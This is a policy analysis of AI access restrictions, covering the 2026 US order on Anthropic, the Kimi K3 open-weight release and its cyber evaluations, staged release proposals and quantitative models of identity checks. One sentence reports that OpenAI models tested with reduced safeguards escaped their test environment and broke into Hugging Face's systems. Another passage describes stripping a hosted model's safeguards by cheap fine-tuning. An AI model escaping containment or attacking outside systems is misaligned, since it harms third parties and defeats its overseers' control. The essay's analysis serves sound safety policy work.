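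Legion argued that the order went beyond what both ECRA and the emergency powers law behind many sanctions allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It asked the judge to cancel the order. It also signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing the order in the meantime (The Next Web, 2026).

Legion dropped the case before it settled any of these questions. It did so after Anthropic restored access, which left little for a judge to stop, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. A short order is therefore hard to challenge, even if it does a lot of damage, because the government can withdraw it before a court rules and issue another one later.

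Kessler pointed to that threat when asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with a voluntary scheme, replying that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to govern how it does so. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to explain its criteria, which officials make the decisions, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal.

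### Allies who can be cut off

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the best AI models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that the June order showed another government can take it away. Businesses in allied countries lost the models without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Some had built them into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task. Buying access from a large cloud company did not help, because the order bound Anthropic whichever company delivered the service. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

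The legal scholar Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the United States deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. The sequence of events mostly supports his view. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, and Americans lost access at the same time as everyone else. But the first customers to regain access were all American organisations, so an electricity company in Denmark waited longer than one in Ohio. A government planning its defences will worry about that order of priority even if nobody intended it as a threat.

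Woodward and Rogoyski also see a risk that the US government will restore access selectively in future and ask for concessions in return. They cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. The risk is somewhat lower because American laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but that commercial interest did not prevent the June order.

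They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, although most of the member countries were American allies, and China built BeiDou. Together with Russia's system, these cost tens of billions of dollars.

A country would find it much harder to build its own leading AI models than its own navigation system, because a navigation system stays useful for many years and a leading model soon falls behind. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training leading models has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If that continued, a country that matched the leaders today would need nearly 14 times the budget in three years to keep up. No country outside the United States and China is close to building such models independently.

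Most countries can afford to run somebody else's model on their own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that secure national infrastructure for this would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. It would serve government departments and critical services, using either open-weight or licensed models. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which repairs to make first, does not need the best model available. Woodward and Rogoyski also see the danger as a future one rather than an immediate one, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failures like unpatched software.

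The five senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models, and cited as evidence that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. The rise reflects investors' expectations, or perhaps only their general excitement about AI, and doesn't show that any customer switched. But customers do have a reason to switch, because a government that keeps a copy of an open-weight model on its own servers can continue using it whatever Washington decides. Attackers targeting that government can also continue using the model.

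## Kimi K3 and the dispute over open frontier weights

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after the US government lifted its order on Anthropic's models, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and eleven days later it let anyone download the weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that independent measures placed the model within one generation of the leading American ones. An applicant whom Anthropic or OpenAI had refused could now use Kimi K3 instead. The release therefore gives some idea of how effective gated access is once a free substitute exists. It also set off a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict open weights.

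### What the testers found

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, about seven times as much as those of Llama 3.1 405B, so few people can run the model at home. But anyone can rent suitable machines, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot's custom licence lets other companies run the model on their own hardware.

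Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability before the weights came out. They published their results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The other test gives the model a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where it has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

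| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws for which the model's exploit could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the previous leader among open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Kimi K3 did not produce a complete Chrome exploit in these tests. For this purpose it was no substitute for the best closed models, so restricting access to those models still kept a dangerous capability out of reach.

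Kimi K3 was a more useful substitute to someone attacking a small, poorly defended company. It succeeded in only one of ten attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI puts the cost of a run of this length with an older Claude model at about $85, so 22 runs at that price would cost less than $2,000. However, a real company might notice the failed attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a way in that was built deliberately. With only ten attempts, one success is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

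UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an unvetted user, the gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models is therefore smaller than the table suggests, and Kimi K3, though weaker, may be more helpful for some requests.

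Safeguards on closed models can also block legitimate users. In July, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards interfered because the logs contained real attack code. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A vetted-access programme can prevent this if the defender has joined beforehand, but a company under attack can't wait two days for approval.

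### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open model does now. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before Kimi K3's weights came out, measures this lag for hacking. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running list of its own measurements in *Open-weight models*. CAISI has assessed several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose results appear in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

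| Measured by | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

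Estimates of open models' lag vary partly with the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the questions may have got into the training data. Either way, a claim that an open model has caught up on one public benchmark deserves some suspicion.

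It is less clear whether the gap is closing. On hacking, it has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found for open models released between January and September 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI's estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

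Z.ai said in August that its next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026)). Epoch AI's broader index, published in October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. Measured from its launch, that makes it comparable to closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the index is right, Mythos still had no open equivalent after half a year, and the members of Project Glasswing got at least the minimum head start Anthropic had hoped to give them.

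GLM-5.3 is dangerous even though it does not match Mythos. Mozilla often publishes the repair for a Firefox flaw in its source code before users receive the update. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks that need one click from the victim. It did so for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This limits what restricting access to Mythos can achieve by itself. When defenders use Mythos to find and repair hundreds of flaws, an attacker with an ungated model can use the published repairs to develop attacks before users receive the update.

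### The letter and the reply

Before Moonshot had released the weights, American officials threatened to act against the company. Uren reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, accused it of distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the accusation. Officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models.

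On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories admit that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that outsiders can find and repair more flaws in an open model, and that a few closed models create "single points of failure". They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

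The June shutdown supports the argument about single points of failure, since one letter to one company took two leading models away from everyone. But waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor approach to open models, because nobody can reverse a release and thousands of people may hold copies by the time the harm is demonstrated.

More than 200 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) by August, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter. Google and OpenAI keep their best models closed, and the letter did not commit them to open anything. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign. Commercial interest explains much of the position on both sides, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed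 ones.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, a risk he thinks is the same whether or not the weights are open. He also worries about misuse in cyber or biological attacks. He thinks a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about that either, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

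Amodei is right about the ban. The ban would repeat the mistake of the encryption controls, which mainly stopped people who obeyed the law. It would also have taken GLM-5.2 away from Hugging Face during an attack.

Amodei disagrees most sharply with the letter about defence. The signatories assume that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers, whereas he expects biology to favour attackers heavily, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread. In software, the balance seems to depend on how fast defenders can act. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, who says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article answers that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. The Firefox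 result supports the critic, at least until updates reach users faster.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also prefers mandatory testing to a ban and would apply it whatever the model's origin. But testing has a different problem, which is that an American test cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has gone far toward such testing. The White House's voluntary review of leading models reportedly leaves out open ones, and the Chinese draft rule of October would give open releases an automatic licence.

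### Does restriction only move the risk?

Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used forbidden AI tools, to support the claim that restriction drives people to act in secret. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips.

Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that the result was more dangerous than unrestricted access would have been. An employee who pastes a report into a forbidden chatbot may leak data but is not planning an attack. Refused users who turn to an open model also get one that is some months behind the best, a gap that still matters for the most serious hacking.

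The argument is strongest against a restriction by a single company or country. Someone Anthropic refuses can use Kimi K3 instead, because Moonshot chose to publish it. The argument would be much weaker if every developer able to build such a model agreed to withhold the weights, since most refused users would then have no comparable alternative. For now, it is safe to assume that developers won't all agree to do so.

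Gomes adds that closed models have the same weakness as open ones if the provider lets customers fine-tune them. In one experiment, researchers removed the safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. This is a fair criticism of the safeguards, but OpenAI could screen the training data, close the account or stop offering fine-tuning. Moonshot can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's machine.

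The claim about power is stronger. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Those figures come from one platform, whose customers probably care more than most about price, but they show that many developers now have an alternative to the American companies. Sharma sees this as a new dependence, because Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the services around them. It is milder than dependence on a hosted model because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, but users still rely on Moonshot or another developer to publish the next model.

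### Evidence before release

Amodei wants models tested before release partly because nobody can recall open weights afterwards. People who agree that release is irreversible can still disagree about whether to delay it, because that depends on the chance of serious harm and on what competitors will publish. Suppose that opening a model brings one unit of benefit a month, so a three-month test loses three units. If there is a 5% chance that the model would do 100 units of harm, and the test would catch 80% of dangerous models, the test prevents four units of harm on average, which is more than the delay loses. If the chance of serious harm is 2%, the test prevents only 1.6 units, which is less. If a competitor will soon publish an equally dangerous model, the delay prevents only the harm that would have happened before then.

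Developers rarely supply the evidence. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They found that only one family met all four of the standards they propose for open weights, and that most met none. Many of the other models are probably too weak to be dangerous, but a developer who says there is no evidence of danger has often not looked very hard for it.

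Government testing alone is not enough. AISI and CAISI published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only a selection of tests. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They tested only hacking, so their results do not cover biology.

### Opening a model in stages

The American company Thinking Machines Lab proposes a middle course in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A developer would widen access step by step:

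- a hosted model for a limited group, so that defenders can repair their systems first;
- a hosted model for the public, with monitoring;
- hosted fine-tuning, which lets users train the model on their own data while the weights stay with the provider;
- open weights.

Vetted safety researchers could also study a model's internal workings before release. A developer moves to the next step only when the evidence supports it, so some models may never reach the last step. Identity checks under this plan are mostly temporary and end after defenders have had some months with the model. Temporary checks make sense because a substitute model will make them pointless.

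The company says it tested its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, internally, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The last test is the right one for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them the same way. The altered versions were no more dangerous than existing open models, so the company went ahead with the release.

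A developer that isn't in the lead can sensibly compare its model with those already available, but this lets the least cautious developer set the standard for the rest. Once Kimi K3 was public, another company could publish a model just as good at hacking and truthfully say that it had added little risk. Thinking Machines calls such a comparison important but not sufficient, and says it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. It admits that its plan is not yet a complete standard, because it has not settled what evidence would justify taking the next step or what should prevent it. The company has a commercial reason to favor the plan's hosted fine-tuning stage, because it sells that service, though this doesn't make the stage less useful.

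According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk and released them only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners. Two weeks may be enough to find out what a model can do, but the slow repairs after Project Glasswing showed that it is not enough to fix the vulnerabilities a model finds.

### Downloads for verified researchers

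Özcan and colleagues would keep most models open but let only credentialed researchers download the weights of those that exceed a safety threshold and still have clear scientific value. Their examples of similar restricted access are dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank. Both check researchers and hold them to security standards before sharing sensitive records.

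The comparison is only partly reassuring, because few people want copies of strangers' medical records, whereas many wanted LLaMA, which soon leaked. A capable model would attract at least as much interest. But if an open equivalent will appear in about half a year, a verified download only has to stay secure until then. If each of 20 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the file in that time, the chance of a leak is about 18%. With several hundred recipients, a leak is close to certain. The proposal could therefore work for a handful of laboratories, but not for everyone with a university post.

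Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, where researchers can work with a model without receiving its weights. For most purposes this seems better than a verified download, because the developer can end access if something goes wrong. A download is worth the extra risk mainly for work that the developer's servers cannot support or that the developer should not be able to watch, such as an independent investigation of the developer. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these channels, which would leave most of the world without those models.

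### What export controls can still reach

Export controls can't reach the Kimi K3 weights now that they have been published. American law generally doesn't control published weights, and Moonshot released these from China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". The possible chokepoints are the company that made the model, the chips for its next model, and the machines that run the current one.

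Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology. This could slow its next model. The listing could perhaps also discourage large-scale distillation. It would not delete existing copies of Kimi K3's weights or, by itself, forbid an American company from using weights it had already downloaded.

Chip controls target the next model more directly. Lawfare's article calls them a cautionary tale because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. Just Security says that such controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed against innovation that spreads through open releases. However, the narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have caught up completely without them. Amodei blames smuggling and distillation for much of the progress, which is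 an argument for better enforcement.

The machines that run Kimi K3 are harder to control than its size suggests. At one byte per weight, about 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it. The American rule of November 2026 on remote computing applies only from around 2,500 advanced chips, so it would not cover someone running a single copy. A cloud company could check smaller customers, but it would also have to find out which model they were running, and most customers would object to that. Size is also a temporary obstacle, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor match the leading models within a year or less.

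## How much misuse an identity check can prevent

An identity check prevents no misuse if the misuser it turns away switches to an equally good substitute, such as Kimi K3 for some purposes. How much misuse a check prevents depends on a few quantities. Nobody has measured most of them, but the cases so far suggest which ones matter.

| Case | Subject of the check | Monitoring after entry | How the check failed | Arrival of a substitute | People wrongly excluded |
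|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption downloads, 1990s | Location or citizenship, mostly self-declared | No | Copies were abroad in about two weeks | Some existed already; browser add-ons followed in months | Green card holders, people who mistyped a form |
| Bank accounts | Identity, owners, expected use | Yes | Shell companies hid owners | At once, at another bank or in cash | Migrants, charities, money-transfer firms |
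| LLaMA and AlphaFold 3 | Employer and non-commercial purpose | No | LLaMA leaked in a week; rivals rebuilt AlphaFold 3 | Four to five months | Independent scientists, small companies |
| Export licences for weights | Destination and, in the US rule, headquarters | Mostly no | The US never enforced its rule; China's is a draft | Not tested | Nobody yet |
| Regional bans on Claude | Location, employer, ownership | Yes | Resellers ran thousands of false accounts | Open models, roughly four to eight months behind | Possibly Russians living abroad |
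| Vetted access for hacking | Organisation, staff, purpose | Yes | Outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access | Probably none in the first six months | Independent researchers, small firms |
| June 2026 order | Nationality and location | Yes, until the shutdown | Anthropic could not sort its users | Already available, by Anthropic's tests | Every user, including Americans |
| Kimi K3 weights | None | No | There was no check | It was itself a substitute | Nobody by rule, though few can run it |

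Banking is the only field where researchers have tried to measure whether identity checks reduced crime. For AI models, one has to estimate the effect from its parts.

### The marginal-risk framework

Much of the reasoning comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of an open model. An analyst should:

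1. name the threat and the likely attackers;
2. describe the existing risk;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence of added risk;
5. consider how easily defences could adapt;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

The answers can go out of date quickly. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, and knew of no malicious user who had successfully used one for that purpose. By October 2026, Epoch AI could use an open model to turn Firefox fixes into working attacks. The framework also doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

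For an identity check, the same comparison turns on what refused applicants do next.

### Substitutes

Suppose a check stops a share *d* of misusers, and a share *s* of those find a substitute. Misuse then falls by:

*d*(1 − *s*)

With *d* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.8, the check stops 70 out of 100 misusers, but 56 of those 70 find a substitute, so misuse falls by only 14%. These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the table below.

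| Situation | *d* | *s* | Fall in misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.7 | 0.8 | 14% |
| Much stricter check, same substitutes | 0.95 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Same check, few substitutes | 0.7 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Weak check, few substitutes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 32% |
| Skilled misusers, close open equivalent | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.5% |

A weak identity check on a model with few substitutes prevents more misuse than a strict check on a model with many. A provider should therefore find out what similar models its refused applicants can download elsewhere before it spends a lot on inspecting passports.

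*s* depends on the task. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026, Kimi K3 was a usable substitute for Mythos in attacking a small, badly defended company but not in breaking into Chrome. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argued in June that open models were already close enough to make the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless.

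A substitute can also be usable but worse than the gated model. If everyone who switched in the starting example could do only half as much harm with the substitute, total harm would fall by 42% instead of 14%.

Some people lack the hardware to run open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and adapting them takes equipment and expertise. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3. But people without the hardware can pay a hosting company a small amount to run an open model for them. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices.

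Companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones their customers use, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them on monitoring. If most of these companies also checked their customers' identities, fewer unskilled people would find a substitute, but a misuser with enough processors could run a model without a hosting company.

### Skilled and unskilled misusers

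Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify which attackers they have in mind before testing a model. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A single value of *d* or *s* hides how attackers differ in these respects.

Suppose 90 of 100 misusers are unskilled, and an identity check stops 80% of them, but 30% of those it stops find a substitute. Suppose it stops only 20% of the ten skilled misusers, and 90% of those it stops find a substitute. The number of misusers then falls by about 51%. But if each skilled misuser does 20 times as much harm as an unskilled one, total harm falls by only about 19%.

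An identity check is most useful when the model would give unskilled people an ability they lack. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models could let people with limited biology training match or outperform experts on computer-based tasks. The result does not show that the same people could do the laboratory work.

### A million applicants

Even an accurate check refuses far more innocent people than misusers if misusers are rare. Suppose a million people apply, 100 of them are misusers, and the check catches 70% of the misusers while refusing 2% of everyone else. It stops 70 misusers and wrongly refuses about 20,000 people, or roughly 286 for each misuser stopped. If 80% of the stopped misusers then find a substitute, the provider has refused about 1,400 innocent people for each misuser it prevented from doing harm.

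The provider can wrongly refuse far fewer people by checking only those who want a dangerous feature. If 10,000 of the million applicants want it, including all 100 misusers, the same check still stops 70 misusers but wrongly refuses only 198 people. Everyone else can use the ordinary service without an identity check.

Little public data exists on real error rates. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%.

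The number of accounts Anthropic wrongly closed in early 2026 is probably above 42,000, since some honest users never appeal and Anthropic judges the appeals itself. It is probably well below 1.2 million, which is about 11% of all the bans, since an honest user is more likely to appeal than someone running a thousand false accounts. These figures cover violations of any Anthropic policy, including the regional rules, so they do not give an error rate for identity checks.

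### Fifty recipients or five thousand

For downloaded weights, the number of recipients matters as much as the quality of the check. If each recipient has a chance *p* of leaking the file, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each recipient's chance of leaking the file, *p*, is an illustrative 0.1%, 50 recipients give about a 5% chance of a leak, and 5,000 give about 99%. Better vetting helps, but even if it cut *p* to 0.01%, 5,000 recipients would still give a 39% chance of a leak. With *p* at 0.1%, the developer could approve at most 105 recipients and keep the chance of a leak below 10%.

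The count of recipients should include everyone who can copy the file. If 50 laboratories each give 100 employees access, there are 5,000 recipients, and Mistral's model leaked through an employee of an organization that had access. The chances of a leak are also not fully independent, because one flaw in software that all the laboratories use could expose every copy.

After a leak, refused applicants can get the model itself, so *s* is close to 1 for anyone able to run it and the check prevents almost no misuse. Approving very few recipients avoids this, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a closed model can limit the defensive benefits to a narrow group and leave defenders dependent on the vendor's private decisions.

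### A second chance to catch a misuser

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls access control the most consequential protection for biological AI models, because it determines whether anyone can enforce the later safeguards. If a model is hosted, monitoring can make up for a looser initial identity check.

Suppose the entry check catches only 40% of misusers, but monitoring catches half of the remaining 60% before they do serious harm. Together they stop 70%, as many as the stricter check in the earlier example. If the looser check wrongly refuses 0.2% of honest applicants, about 2,000 people are turned away at the start instead of 20,000. Monitoring will also shut out some honest users, but the provider can look at what they did before it decides.

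This works only if the misuser needs more than a few answers.

### Deterrence

In the formula, a misuser is either stopped or not, but many people give up when a task becomes too much trouble. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates this effect by measuring how many hours of work safeguards add. One team of testers tries to get harmful answers from an AI system, and another tries to get around the identity checks and open new accounts after a ban. The developer adds up the time they need and compares it with experts' estimates of how long a novice attacker would persist. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

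Suppose an attack takes 100 hours with an unrestricted model, and safeguards add 60 hours. If 30% of would-be attackers would spend 100 hours on it but only 12% would spend 160, the safeguards reduce the number who complete the attack by 60%. A tester who kept trying would report that the safeguards stop nobody, because everyone can get past them eventually. The simple formula can therefore badly underestimate how much a check deters casual misusers.

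Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also find their approach hard to apply when a few requests can cause serious harm.

### Delay

A check can also be useful for a while even if every misuser eventually finds a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats the arrival of a substitute as a random event that is equally likely at any moment. In its illustrative baseline, a sophisticated attacker waits about 1.05 years on average, so the share who have found a substitute after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−0.95*t*). If a check initially stops 70% of these attackers, it still keeps 55% of them from misusing this model or a substitute after three months, 27% after a year and 10% after two years.

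That delay is most valuable if defenders use it. Commey calculates that if defenders need two years on average to install their repairs and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11% chance of finishing first. The same formula gives 70% with the baseline times of about five months for defenders and a year for attackers. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing suggest that many open-source projects are closer to the first case.

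Restricting a model also delays the defenders whom the provider refuses. In Commey's baseline, they need 1.43 years on average to find a substitute, longer than attackers need. A few hundred organisations are approved to use the American models with the strongest hacking ability, but ORF Middle East argues that whoever draws up such a list cannot predict who will be attacked next. If a hospital can't get a model it needs to investigate a break-in, the damage may be much greater than the inconvenience of losing an ordinary account.

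Commey compares controlled access with three ways of releasing weights under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access is best in 18% of the combinations overall, but in 38% of those where casual misuse is most severe. It also does better when sophisticated attackers take longer to find substitutes. The 18% falls to 8% or rises to 32% when Commey changes the range of assumptions, so these percentages are not probabilities.

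Better estimates would need data that nobody has collected. The measurements Commey lists as missing include how long attackers take to find a substitute, how many attackers could act only with an easy public release, and how often providers block legitimate defensive work.

### One catastrophic user

Counting misusers is misleading if one of them could do more harm than all the others together. If *d* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.8 also apply to that person, the check has a 14% chance of preventing that harm. That could justify many wrongful refusals, but a person determined enough to attempt a mass killing may also be unusually persistent in seeking a substitute.

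The best available numbers are expert guesses about biology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 specialists and 22 successful generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' median answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

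| Scenario | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed weights, protection against jailbreaks, and a legal duty on suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, they would remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk. For an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, that reduction would save an average of 850 lives in that year. An identity check that contributed a tenth of the reduction would save 85, which seems to justify refusing many applications if most of the people refused can still use a safer model.

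In a later survey, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills (Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

The 2025 results do not include a separate figure for identity checks by AI companies. The only customer check among the safeguards was at the DNA supplier, which may be the better place for it. Someone refused by an AI company can download an open model instead, but DNA is a physical product, so if the law required every supplier to check its customers, anyone refused would probably have far fewer alternatives.
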